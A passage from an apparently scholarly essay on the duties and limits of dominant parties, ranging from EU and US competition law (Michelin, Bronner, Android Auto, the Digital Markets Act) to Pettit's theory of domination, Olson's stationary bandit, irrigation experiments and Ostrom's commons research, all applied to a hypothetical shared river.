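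Consultation may reveal a cheaper way to protect the farmers. Suppose their ditches leak, and repairs costing 20 would reduce their loss under Project A from 60 to 10. The upstream state could pay them 30, enough for the repairs and the remaining loss, and keep 60 of its gain. Without the repairs, full compensation would leave it only 30. The state might not learn about the ditches without asking the farmers.

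Project B is hard to reconcile with Article 5, which sets the goal of "optimal and sustainable" use of a river, because the project destroys more value than it creates. But the law also gives special regard to vital human needs. This could justify the project if the upstream gain of 90 were drinking water for villages with no other source, and the farmers' loss of 120 were profit from cotton.

If the upstream state built Project B without such a reason, the farmers' government might have no court that could hear its case, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If both states are members of the convention, Article 33 lets either one demand an impartial fact-finding commission. The commission can recommend a solution, but the upstream state only has to consider it in good faith.

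## Special duties for dominant firms in competition law

Unlike a state on a shared river, which has a right to a fair share of the water, a firm has no right to a fair share of a market's customers. A baker who takes all his neighbour's trade by selling better bread does her no wrong, even if she has to close. Competition law therefore cannot forbid a dominant firm to harm its rivals, but it does restrict the means the firm may use.

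### The rule in *Michelin*

The European Commission (1981) fined Michelin's Dutch subsidiary 680,000 European Currency Units (the forerunner of the euro) over the discounts it gave tyre dealers for reaching sales targets. The subsidiary dominated the Dutch market for new replacement tyres for lorries and buses. Michelin appealed and argued, with the French government's support, that the Commission was penalising it for the quality of its products.

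In *Michelin v Commission* (1983), the European Court of Justice rejected that argument. It said that a finding of dominance is not a criticism of the firm, but that a dominant firm, whatever the reasons for its position, has a special responsibility "not to allow its conduct to impair genuine undistorted competition". The Court upheld the main finding about the discounts, though it reduced the fine.

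The textbook chapter *Article 102 TFEU* (2013) concludes that dominance alone is never an offence, and gives Microsoft and Intel as examples of firms that owe their position to invention and enterprise. Such firms have the same responsibility as a former state monopoly. Nozick, by contrast, gave the inventor of a drug more freedom than the owner of the only water hole in a desert. In Hohfeld's terms, a dominant firm keeps the privilege of competing but loses the privilege of using some methods that its smaller rivals may use.

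### Why the same discount can be lawful for one firm and not another

The Advocate General gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules. In his Michelin opinion, reproduced on lagen.nu, he said the company's size mattered because with a smaller market share it would have needed larger discounts to keep its dealers loyal.

In a simplified example, a dealer needs 1,000 tyres a year, at a list price of €100 each. His customers insist on the dominant brand for 800 of them, and he can buy the other 200 from anyone. The dominant maker offers 5% off every tyre if he buys all 1,000 from it. A small maker offers 5% off the 200 he could buy from it.

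| | Dominant maker | Small maker |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres the dealer must buy from it anyway | 800 | 0 |
| Tyres he could buy elsewhere | 200 | 200 |
| Discount he loses on the 800 by buying the 200 elsewhere | €4,000 | Nothing |
| Price per tyre that a rival must beat | €75 | €95 |

A dealer who buys the 200 tyres from a rival loses €4,000 on the others, or €20 for each tyre he switches. The rival therefore has to charge less than €75. If both firms can make a tyre for €80, the rival loses money on every sale, while the dominant maker earns €15 on every tyre.

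Allendesalazar Corcho (2007), in *Can We Finally Say Farewell to the “Special Responsibility” of Dominant Companies*, collected other examples of conduct that the European courts have forbidden only to dominant firms. A dominant firm may have to avoid terms that most of its competitors use, even if its customers ask for them. It is not always allowed to offer a discount only to the customers it might lose, or to match a smaller competitor's promotional price.

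Under the two-step test in the Commission's 2026 guidelines, conduct distorts competition if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals (Dechert, *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted As Part Of The Modernisation*, 2026). Competition on the merits means winning customers through, for example, lower prices, better quality or new products. The Commission does not have to prove that consumers have already suffered. According to Mondaq's *Adoption Of The Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuses Under Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission needs specific evidence that the effect on rivals is more than hypothetical, but it presumes that exclusive dealing distorts competition unless the firm shows otherwise.

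### Defences, and who may judge safety

A dominant firm can defend its conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary, for example for technical reasons. It can also argue that the conduct produced efficiencies that outweigh the harm to competition, but it must prove that the efficiencies are real, that it could not have achieved them by less restrictive means, that consumers benefit, and that effective competition survives. Dechert notes that the guidelines also recognise investment, resilience and sustainability as possible benefits.

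A dominant firm's special responsibility is a duty and does not make the firm the market's regulator. Claiming to protect the public gives it little extra freedom. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, made it hard for customers to use other companies' nails and argued that those nails were unsafe. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), the Court of First Instance held that it is not a dominant firm's task to act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous. Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti could have complained to those authorities.

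### Opening a system to rivals

The hardest question is whether a dominant firm must let rivals use something it built. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to pay a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver his paper through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that Mediaprint would have to agree only if the network was indispensable to his business, with no actual or potential substitute, and if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him and had no objective justification.

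The publisher could not meet these conditions, because he could sell his paper by post and through shops and kiosks. He would also have had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper group with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just for a paper with a circulation as small as his.

The Court later limited this test in a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched an app in Italy that helps drivers find and reserve charging points. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto. At first it said the system had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later it cited security and the cost of making a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

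The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could succeed without the platform. It is enough that the owner developed the platform intending others to use it, that access would make the app more attractive to consumers, and that the refusal could hinder competition. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the Court distinguished Mediaprint's network because Mediaprint had built it for its own use.

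Google may still refuse if a new template would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or be technically impossible. Otherwise it must develop one within a reasonable time, though it may charge an appropriate price that covers its costs and leaves it some benefit. This goes further than a duty not to damage the market, because Google may be forced to build something for a company it doesn't want to serve. That company need not be weak, since Enel's group ran more than 60% of Italy's charging points.

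The ruling also affects owners who want to close a system they have opened. Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, interpret the ruling to mean that a dominant firm is likely to break the law if it gives outsiders access and later hinders some of them. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival digital assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation* (2026). The Commission found that Meta had, at first sight, abused its dominance by blocking them.

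The distinction between closed and open systems protects those who have relied on access, such as farmers who gave up other sources of water because a canal was there. But it may also encourage a firm to keep its next system closed. *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (I)* (2025), a post on the competition-law blog Chillin'Competition, describes the future of the *Bronner* test as uncertain, because so many digital assets are at least partly open to others. The incentive to stay closed is limited, because a car screen that runs only its maker's apps is worth little to drivers.

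### The American argument against forced sharing

American courts are more reluctant to order sharing. A 1996 statute required local telephone companies to let competitors use their networks. Verizon, the established company in New York, was slow to fill its competitors' orders, and regulators penalised it. Trinko, a law firm that bought its service from one of those competitors, then sued Verizon for monopolisation.

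The US Supreme Court dismissed the claim in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). It reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices for a time encourages firms to take risks and invest. Forcing a firm to share its network gives it less reason to build one, and gives its rivals less reason to build their own. Judges would also have to set the price and terms of access, which they do badly, and firms that negotiate over sharing may end up colluding. The Court added that the 1996 statute already dealt with the problem and had a regulator to enforce it.

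The argument is strongest for a new system that somebody paid for at their own risk. It is weaker for Verizon, which inherited much of its network from a regulated monopoly that had not built it in the hope of unregulated profits. Allendesalazar Corcho, though generally critical of the European duty, sees strong reasons for tougher limits on monopolies that began with exclusive rights from the state. Refusing to share can also discourage investment. A developer has little reason to make a better charging app if the owner of the car screen can block it.

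American law still has a narrow exception under which a firm can be liable for ending an arrangement it chose to enter. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because a jury could conclude that it had given up short-term profit to weaken its rival. In *Trinko* the Court described the case as at or near the limit of liability. Courts in both Europe and the United States are therefore more suspicious of a firm that withdraws access than of one that never gave it, but withdrawal is much easier to challenge in Europe.

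### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

A duty to serve others can also come from a rule older than competition law. English judges long required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers to accept all comers at a reasonable price. Travellers could rarely choose between inns or ferries, and someone who offered a service to the public could not refuse particular customers.

*Munn v. Illinois* (1877) extended this reasoning to grain. Nine firms controlled the fourteen warehouses through which Chicago's grain passed on its way east, and they agreed on their prices. Illinois capped those prices, and Munn, who ran a warehouse, objected that this took his property. The US Supreme Court rejected his objection. Chief Justice Morrison Waite, borrowing from a seventeenth-century English judge, reasoned that property becomes "affected with a public interest" when its owner uses it in a way that affects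 the whole community. The owner must then accept regulation for the common good while that use continues.

Justice Stephen Field, who later wrote the opinion that returned Chicago's harbour to Illinois, dissented. He pointed out that the public has an interest in nearly every business, so on this reasoning a legislature could set the price of anything. The Court spent decades deciding which trades qualified for price regulation. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), it stopped trying and upheld a minimum price for milk, although the milk trade was not a monopoly.

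The category of businesses "affected with a public interest" failed as a limit on what legislatures may regulate. But Waite described a real problem when he wrote that the grain warehouses in *Munn v. Illinois* stood in the gateway of commerce and took a toll from everyone who passed. Illinois protected farmers directly by capping what they paid, while the European duty in *Michelin* protects customers only so far as competition does.

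### Duties that begin at a certain size

The Digital Markets Act, an EU regulation of 2022, applies to very large technology companies that control gateways. *Explaining Digital Markets Act* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as setting rules for them in advance instead of punishing them afterwards. Unlike under Article 102, the Commission does not have to define a market or prove an effect on competition.

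The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these thresholds:

- It has had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or had an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
- It provides the same platform service, such as a search engine or an app store, in at least three member states.
- In each of the last three years, that service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

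A company can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate one that falls below the thresholds. In June 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers although they miss the thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that the final decision was still pending on 30 November. Most companies can use the numerical thresholds to work out whether they are likely to be designated, but this exception brings back some of the uncertainty.

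Several duties limit how a gatekeeper may alter its own platform. It may not redesign its search results to rank its own services above similar ones from others. If it gives its own products access to a feature of its operating system, it must give competitors equally effective access free of charge, though it may take measures to protect the system's integrity. It must let businesses tell their customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It also may not make its service worse for people who use these rights.

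Unlike a dominant firm under Article 102, a gatekeeper cannot defend breaking a rule on efficiency grounds. It can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million in two decisions, for favouring its own services in search and for restricting what app developers could tell customers, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The Commission also specified which Android features Google must open to competing assistants and what search data it must share with rivals. Google has appealed against both specifications. Apple, which the Commission had fined €500 million in 2025, lost its challenge to its gatekeeper status, as Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status on App Store* reported.

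The Act required the Commission to review it by 3 May 2026. A month after that deadline, Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) gave a mixed assessment, citing fines, delayed features and unclear benefits. The delays do hurt European users. In 2024, for example, Apple withheld from them a feature that shows a phone's screen on a computer, and blamed the interoperability rules. But a company that dislikes a law has reason to make its drawbacks visible, so the delay alone does not show that the rules made the feature unworkable.

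*Cosmetic compliance* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, collects evidence that six gatekeepers probably still break the rules often. If that is right, the benefits of the rules may be unclear partly because compliance is weak.

### Vagueness and the charge of punishing success

Allendesalazar Corcho argues that the phrase "special responsibility" does not help anyone decide what is forbidden. The Court objected to Michelin counting a dealer's purchases over one year, yet the Commission accepted a year for the plasterboard maker British Gypsum and six months for British Airways, while Coca-Cola was allowed only three months. He also finds the duty paradoxical, because a dominant firm is defined by its ability to act independently of its competitors, and the law requires it to do so by forbidding terms that they all use.

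He is right about the phrase, which identifies who has the duty but not what they must do, so firms need more specific tests. The best known is whether the conduct could exclude a rival as efficient as the dominant firm. A company knows its own costs, so it can apply this test before it sets a price, as in the tyre example, where the cost was €80. But the test may not protect a new rival that would become efficient if it could first win enough customers.

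The Commission's 2026 guidelines rely on that test mainly for prices. Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026) criticises them as a return to formalism, with presumptions of harm that make cases easier for the Commission to win. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, welcomes a single framework but thinks it leaves the Commission too much room to treat vigorous competition as exclusion. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, says in The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* that the guidelines give companies clarity and predictability. They are clearer than the phrase from *Michelin*. But they bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* notes, so they cannot settle the law.

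The Digital Markets Act specifies fairly exactly what a gatekeeper must do, but because its rules are precise, they also forbid conduct that would have been harmless or useful in a particular case. Sidiropoulos (2020), in *The Influence of EU’s Constitutional and Institutional Peculiarities on the Interpretation*, argues that Article 102 nevertheless needs clear tests because authorities and courts across the EU have to apply it consistently.

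Michelin's complaint that the law punishes success is less convincing. A firm that wins 60% of a market with better tyres may keep its customers, its profits and its freedom to improve the tyres or cut their price. It loses the use of methods that work because customers already depend on it. The complaint is stronger where a firm must share the thing that made it successful. That is why the *Bronner* test was so strict and why the limits *Android Auto* placed on that test matter.

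### Why a dominant firm is not a trustee

The duty protects the competitive process. The Court accepts that competition on the merits may drive less efficient firms out of business (Monti and de Streel 2023, *Exploitative Abuses*). Unlike a trustee, who would breach their duty by ruining a beneficiary in this way, a dominant firm owes its rivals no loyalty and may put its own profit first.

Article 102 also gives customers some direct protection by forbidding unfair prices and trading conditions, though the Commission has rarely used this part of the law. Monti and de Streel, whose research was partly funded by a technology trade association, want authorities to use it cautiously. High prices attract new competitors, and an authority that corrects a price once may have to supervise it for years. The ban stops a firm from taking too much from its customers, but it doesn't require the firm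 to run the market for their benefit. In the United States, a lawful monopolist may generally charge what it likes.

Competition law would judge Projects A and B by how the dominant firm makes its gain, not by their totals. Suppose the upstream party is a dominant company that built a canal to sell water to farmers and also grows vegetables in competition with them. If it earns 90 by growing better vegetables, the farmers have no complaint, whether they lose 60 or 120 in sales. If it earns 90 by cutting off their water, it probably has to justify either project. The Commission's guidelines extend the reasoning of *Android Auto* to other inputs that a dominant firm develops for outsiders, according to Mayer Brown, and a canal could be one of them.

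Project A's joint gain of 30 would not be a sufficient defence, because it leaves out the people who buy vegetables. The company would have to show that these buyers benefit and that enough farmers stay in business to compete with it. A household that only drinks from the canal competes with nobody, so the rule against exclusion gives it little protection. It would have to rely on the ban on unfair terms, or on a law like the one that capped grain charges in Illinois.

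## The case that nobody should hold such power

Political philosophers who call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, object to any dominant party that only its own conscience restrains. On their view, the people under its power suffer a wrong even if it treats them well. European competition law lets a firm keep its dominant position as long as it does not abuse it. Republicans would approve of the courts and authorities that enforce this rule, because enforcement makes customers less dependent on the firm's good behaviour.

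### Kind masters

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts with the example of a Roman slave whose gentle master lets him do much as he likes. The slave may live this way all his life, but Pettit calls this domination because the master could interfere at any time. For Pettit, interfering means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics, but never would, still dominates her because she needs his permission to speak freely.

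Pettit's best-known example is the marriage of Nora and Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. Suppose he wishes her only good and even regrets having the power. Nora can then do as she likes, but she has no protection if he changes his mind. She would need a different marriage law to have that protection, however kind her husband was.

Not every such power is seriously objectionable. Pettit is concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, moving house or getting access to material resources. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The protection need not be complete or come from the law. The prospect of disgrace may be enough to stop a rich man from bullying his neighbours.

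Pettit argues that people have reason to mind a power even if its holder is never going to use it, because they can worry about being in someone's power as well as about how likely the harm is. A trustworthy master makes harm less likely but still has power over them.

It is hard to show that the second worry is separate from the first. India's planned dam below Tibet does not clearly show it. China's power over the river is already costing India something, but India wants the dam partly because it thinks China might use that power, which is the first worry. Nora's case is better evidence because it assumes Torvald's goodwill, and most people would still want her to have the legal right to leave. But some of them may want this only because they doubt that anyone's goodwill is certain to last thirty years.

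The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real wrong is being ranked as another person's inferior. Pettit points out that, on this view, Torvald could solve Nora's problem by neither using nor welcoming his power. Kolodny also holds that a person cannot be the inferior of a collective body such as a state, though she may be the inferior of its officials. The dominant party in a shared system is usually a state or a company, so Pettit's account describes the farmers' position more directly.

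### The farmers' complaint

The upstream party can already hold back the river, so the crops the farmers plant each spring will grow only if it lets them have the water. On Pettit's account, this gives the farmers a complaint before the upstream party decides anything about Projects A and B, and they would still have one if it abandoned both.

This complaint applies even if the upstream party inherited its gates and has never misused them. Pettit warns against turning every complaint about domination into an accusation, because sometimes the only party to complain to is a bystander that could change the arrangement, such as a government.

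A poor state that contains the river's source but cannot afford a dam might one day gain the power to hold back water, but Pettit distinguishes the possibility of future domination from actual domination. He also says that a party must know about its power to have it. Oddly, this means that if an upstream government has forgotten what an old gate can do, the farmers become less free when an engineer explains it to the minister.

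Pettit's argument is uncomfortable for supporters of stewardship. Suppose the upstream party accepts every duty anyone has proposed for it. It maintains the gates, listens to the farmers and pays for any damage. If the farmers can neither challenge its decisions nor take control of the gates away from it, they still have a master, though a better one. A court that can enforce a trust against the upstream party partly solves this problem, but a promise to behave like a trustee does not.

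The argument doesn't rule out either project, because it concerns who makes the decision. If the upstream party decides alone, even a well-compensated Project A is an exercise of arbitrary power. Farmers who share control of the decision may still lose, but Pettit's test is whether the losers have good reason to think the result was tough luck and not necessarily the work of a hostile or indifferent will. His example is a public decision to build a prison near someone's home. Farmers with seats on a river commission could accept losing a vote on Project A if the commission also ruled against upstream towns when the facts favoured the farmers. They would find it harder to see Project B as tough luck, because they would lose more than anyone gains.

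### Checking the checkers

A state strong enough to restrain every dominant party could also dominate its citizens. Pettit describes three powers it must not have: to keep people inside its borders, to treat individuals differently as it pleases, and to impose whatever general laws it likes. A right to leave removes the power to confine people. Independent courts and the rule of law limit discrimination. To control the choice of laws, citizens need to be able to select those who govern and, between elections, to contest what they do in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

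Hungary shows why choosing who holds such power is not enough. The voters who removed Fidesz gave its successor the same power to rewrite the constitution, so until the next election the new minority parties depend heavily on the majority's restraint.

Kolodny and the political philosopher Thomas Simpson argue that Pettit's solution creates another master. If the people together can control the state, they can presumably also use that power against any individual. Pettit replies that a group has the power to do only what its members have a plan for doing together. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly prevent collisions, but those rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists together. Elections likewise let voters replace a government without giving them a way to persecute one household.

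This is a good defence of elections but a weaker one of a river commission, which meets, deliberates and can make new plans. Pettit accepts that a local council would dominate part of its district if it could discriminate against the people living there. A commission that controlled the gates could deny one village water to please the others. It would need rules against such treatment and somebody outside it to hear the village's appeal.

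### Why a bandit might look after the village

The opposing case holds that a dominant party with enough to lose will look after the system out of self-interest. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) with a story about bandits. Roving bandits take everything they find, because the next bandit will steal whatever they leave. The villagers have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can collect a regular tax, so he gains from a good harvest. He benefits from leaving the villagers enough to make work worthwhile, and from providing order and other public goods that make them more productive.

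Olson called this an "encompassing interest". It depends on three conditions, which apply to any dominant party:

- It expects to be there for a long time.
- Its position is secure, so that no rival will collect what it leaves behind.
- Its own income rises and falls with what the others produce.

How long the bandit expects to rule matters because destroying something may bring in more at once than preserving it. Suppose an orchard brings him 10 a year in taxes, or 100 if he seizes it and sells the timber. Leaving interest aside, he does better to tax it if he expects to rule for more than ten years. If he expects to last five, he collects 50 by taxing the orchard and 100 by destroying it. Olson drew the same conclusion about rulers who expect a brief tenure.

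The third condition is hard to meet, as the two river projects show. Suppose the upstream party takes a fixed share of the farmers' income and earns 90 from either project. Project B reduces the farmers' income by 120.

| Upstream party's share of the farmers' income | What it loses from Project A | What it loses from Project B | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Builds either |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | Builds either |
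| 80% | 48 | 96 | Builds A but not B |

Self-interest stops Project B only if the upstream party already takes more than 75% of the farmers' income. It never stops Project A or leads the upstream party to compensate anyone. The bandit protects the village's output and gets most of the benefit.

Upstream states usually have no share in downstream harvests. Ethiopia earns money from hydroelectricity but collects nothing from Egyptian crops. A canal company that receives part of each farmer's crop has more reason than such a state to keep the water flowing.

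In *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a Marginal Revolution post, the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether rulers want revenue. Stalin and Mao were settled rulers, but they may have been maximising personal power rather than revenue. A settled ruler also has more to lose from being overthrown, so he may resist reforms that would make his people richer and freer. If so, a long and secure tenure can make a ruler worse.

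Olson's conditions also conflict with Pettit's remedy, because a party that others can remove is not secure, but the conflict is smaller than it looks. Expecting to lose power soon, whatever it does, encourages a party to plunder. A party that will keep its position for as long as it treats the others properly has a long future to protect, and so a reason to behave.

### Bandits in the laboratory and the village

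Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, compared experiments at Arizona State University with others in villages in Thailand and Colombia. The players decided how much to invest in a shared irrigation canal and then how much of its water to take. In both settings the "head-enders", the players nearest the water source, took more than an equal share, but when they took far more, the players downstream revolted. The title compares head-enders to Olson's bandit because they had to leave the others enough to keep the canal going.

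*Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012), a separate analysis of the field experiments, describes 32 groups of five, 24 of villagers and 8 of students. At the start of each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into the canal. The more the group invested, the more water it produced. Player A then took as much water as he or she wanted, followed by B, C, D and E. A unit of water was worth the same as a token kept. Players typically earned one or two days' wages in a session, and they could not talk to each other.

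If everyone invests 5 tokens, the canal produces 40 units of water. Suppose the other four equally share whatever A leaves.

| Water A takes | A's total for the round | Total for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 32 | 37 | 7 |

A player who invests nothing and gets no water still has 10, so once A takes more than half, the others would have done better not to invest.

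If all the players had been selfish and expected the others to be, nobody would have invested and each group would have earned 50 per round. The most a group could earn was 104. In the first ten rounds the groups averaged 72, so they achieved about two fifths of the possible gain from cooperating. Players A and B took significantly more water than D and E. On average, E players put more into the canal than they got out of it.

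The downstream players could not take water back from A, but they could stop investing. Groups invested an average of 22.6 tokens in the round after A took a fifth of the water or less, but only 17.7 after A took half or more. An investment of 22 or 23 tokens produces 40 units of water, while 17 or 18 tokens produce only 20.

Some of this gap may arise because a group that invests little has little water, and A can easily take half of it without being especially greedy. The researchers also ran an analysis that allowed for each group's investment in the previous round. Over the whole experiment, groups still invested less after an unequal division, but in the first ten rounds the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

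Self-interest doesn't explain everything the players did. In position E, the last in the game, students took all the water they could, but villagers left 27% of what they could have taken. In interviews, some villagers explained that there are always people further downstream, or that the trees and birds might need the last drops.

After ten rounds, the groups voted on a new rule for the next ten. Three groups chose to draw the order at random each round. Seven chose equal quotas, with an inspector who turned up whenever someone rolled a six. The other 22 chose taking turns going first, which looks like the obvious way to stop anyone from dominating.

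Taking turns went badly. Players invested more when they were about to go first, then took most of the water, and the others cut their investment in return. Average earnings across all the groups fell from 14.4 to 13.3 per player per round, mainly because of the groups that had chosen rotation, though earnings did become more equal. Each player had become like one of Olson's bandits with a very short reign, whom he would expect to plunder the most. But every group played the last ten rounds under a new rule, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

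In *Irrigation experiments in the lab*, Baggio, Rollins and colleagues (2015) later added random rainfall to the game and ran it with 16 groups of students. In a dry round, the same investment produced 60% less water than usual. The upstream players' behaviour was still by far the most important influence on whether a group succeeded, and variation in rainfall had little effect.

Talking helps unequal parties cooperate. In *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, a laboratory study by Janssen, Anderies and Joshi (2011), the players could discuss what to do. The head-enders tended to limit what they took, the tail-enders responded by investing, and the groups reached high earnings. An independent replication by Jarke-Neuert (2023), under the same title, had more statistical power and found even stronger results.

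In all these games, the tail-enders can bargain because the head-ender needs their investment. Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *Environmental variability and collective action*, designed a similar game so that no single player could maintain the canal. They calculated that a group of wholly selfish players would let it decay and earn 575 tokens over ten rounds, compared with 978 if they cooperated.

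*Vertical Collective Action* (Cardenas, Rodríguez and Johnson, 2015) points out that people at the top of a river basin receive no benefit from protecting the water of those below, who may be unable to repay them. Its experiments involved 639 people from four river basins in Colombia and Kenya. In one of the two games, each player knew whether the other really lived upstream or downstream. The results suggest that downstream players' distrust of people upstream can limit cooperation.

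The experiments therefore support Olson only under his third condition. Head-enders restrained themselves where greed would leave them worse off, and they still took more than an equal share. Pettit could add that greed would leave them worse off because the tail-enders could withhold their tokens, so the restraint came partly from this check on the head-enders and not only from their interest in the canal.

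### What Ostrom found

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage such systems outside the laboratory. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals that their users had run for generations, some for centuries, without a private owner or a central authority. These cases are evidence against the view that a system with unequal users needs one party to control it.

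Ostrom drew eight design principles from the communities that had lasted. Several limit what a powerful user can do. Most people affected by a rule can take part in changing it. Each user receives benefits in proportion to the labour or money they contribute. The monitors answer to the users or are users themselves, and rule-breakers face penalties that start small and increase. Users also have cheap local ways to settle disputes, and outside governments respect their right to organise.

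Her account of irrigation in Spain helps explain why rotation failed in the experiment. Farmers along some Spanish canals also take turns, but each turn has limits and the next farmer is waiting nearby. The waiting farmer makes sure the current one stops on time, and the current one makes sure the next doesn't start early. Players in the experiment could take as much as they liked on their turn, and those waiting could do nothing until the next round. Rotating power seems to work only if somebody can check each holder during his turn.

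In Nepal, Ostrom and her colleagues compared canals run by farmers with canals run by government agencies. The farmers' systems often had cruder equipment, but they generally produced more and delivered water more evenly to the tail end. Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner attributed part of the difference to maintenance. Upstream farmers needed downstream farmers to help rebuild simple dams and clear channels, so they had to leave them water. A permanent concrete dam paid for by a foreign donor can remove that need, and with it the downstream farmers' bargaining power.

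Downstream users can offer more than labour, as rice terraces in Bali show. Cardenas and colleagues note that upstream villages there worried more about pests. Pests starve if neighbouring fields lie empty at the same time, so upstream farmers benefit when downstream farmers coordinate planting with them. This gives upstream farmers a reason to send down the water that makes coordination possible.

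In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found good support for the design principles, although they recommended splitting three of them into more precise parts. Such studies mostly show that successful communities have these features, which doesn't prove that the features cause success. For example, people who already trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to share water.

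Scale is a more serious limit. The cases in Ostrom's book involved between 50 and 15,000 people, each within a single country. Neighbours can watch each other's ditches and shame a cheat at the market, but Egyptian farmers cannot watch or shame the operators of a dam in Ethiopia that way.

### Positions that nobody can break up

A defender of dominant parties can reply that some positions of power cannot be dispersed. Ethiopia is upstream of Egypt, for example, and no treaty can change that. Other positions could be divided, but at great expense. Two competing canals through the same valley would give farmers a choice of supplier but might cost nearly twice as much as one. Dividing control can also increase the chance that one careless holder does damage that the rest would have avoided.

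This reply defeats only the demand to abolish every dominant position, which Pettit does not make. He wants the state to keep enough power to enforce the law, under checks that its citizens control. Similarly, the upstream party could keep its dam while the farmers got seats on the body that sets water releases, access to the flow records, and the right to appeal to a court or arbitrator that could overrule release decisions. These arrangements cost far less than a second canal. The obstacle is usually political, because either the dominant party has to agree to them or someone stronger has to impose them.

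Pettit's theory is less helpful when protection is expensive. Suppose the farmers could drill wells for 40 and no longer need the river. If the upstream party has a one in ten chance of building Project B, the farmers' expected loss is 12, so the wells look like a poor investment. Pettit would count the farmers' independence as a further benefit, but his theory doesn't establish whether it is worth 5 or 50. People who agree that domination is bad can therefore disagree about whether to drill. The case for drilling is strongest where the farmers' basic liberties are at risk and no cheaper check would protect them.

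On some rivers the farmers' government has no court to go to, no seat on a commission and no other source of water. One option then, following Olson's argument, is to give the upstream state a stake in its neighbours' prosperity. If it sold electricity from its dam to the towns downstream, it would lose customers by ruining them. This would give the farmers some protection but also make them more dependent, because the upstream state could threaten to cut off their power as well as their water.

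## Changing a shared system for the better without consent

If everyone who depended on a river could veto changes to it, nobody would dominate the others, but the river would be very hard to improve. Suppose the gain of 90 from Project A is electricity for upstream villagers who now cook indoors over wood fires. If the farmers block the dam to keep water worth 60 to them, the villagers will keep breathing smoke. An improver, someone who defends such changes, can argue that refusing to change a system also harms people, so the upstream party may build Project A without the farmers' consent.

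The improver can add that almost every reform hurts somebody. Railways ruined coach companies, and the abolition of slavery cost slaveholders a lot of money. A rule of unanimous consent would have let coach companies block the railways and slaveholders block abolition. Such a rule favours whoever does well under the present arrangement, however they came to do so.

The farmers can reply that the dam would take water from them, whereas their refusal would take nothing from the villagers. Many people think it is worse to cause a loss than to fail to prevent one. But few of them would let one farmer block a district's only hospital to save a row of beans, so the distinction does not justify a veto over every change.

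The improver's argument has other weaknesses. It justifies only changes that do more good than harm, and the upstream party, which gains 90 from either project, has an incentive to underestimate what the farmers lose. Even if it estimates their loss correctly, it may still owe the farmers the 60 they lose.

### Possible and actual compensation

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few reforms meet this standard. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed looser tests. On Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off. Project A passes because the gain of 90 could cover the loss of 60 and leave 30, while Project B fails. But the winners do not have to pay the compensation, so Project A passes even if the farmers get nothing.

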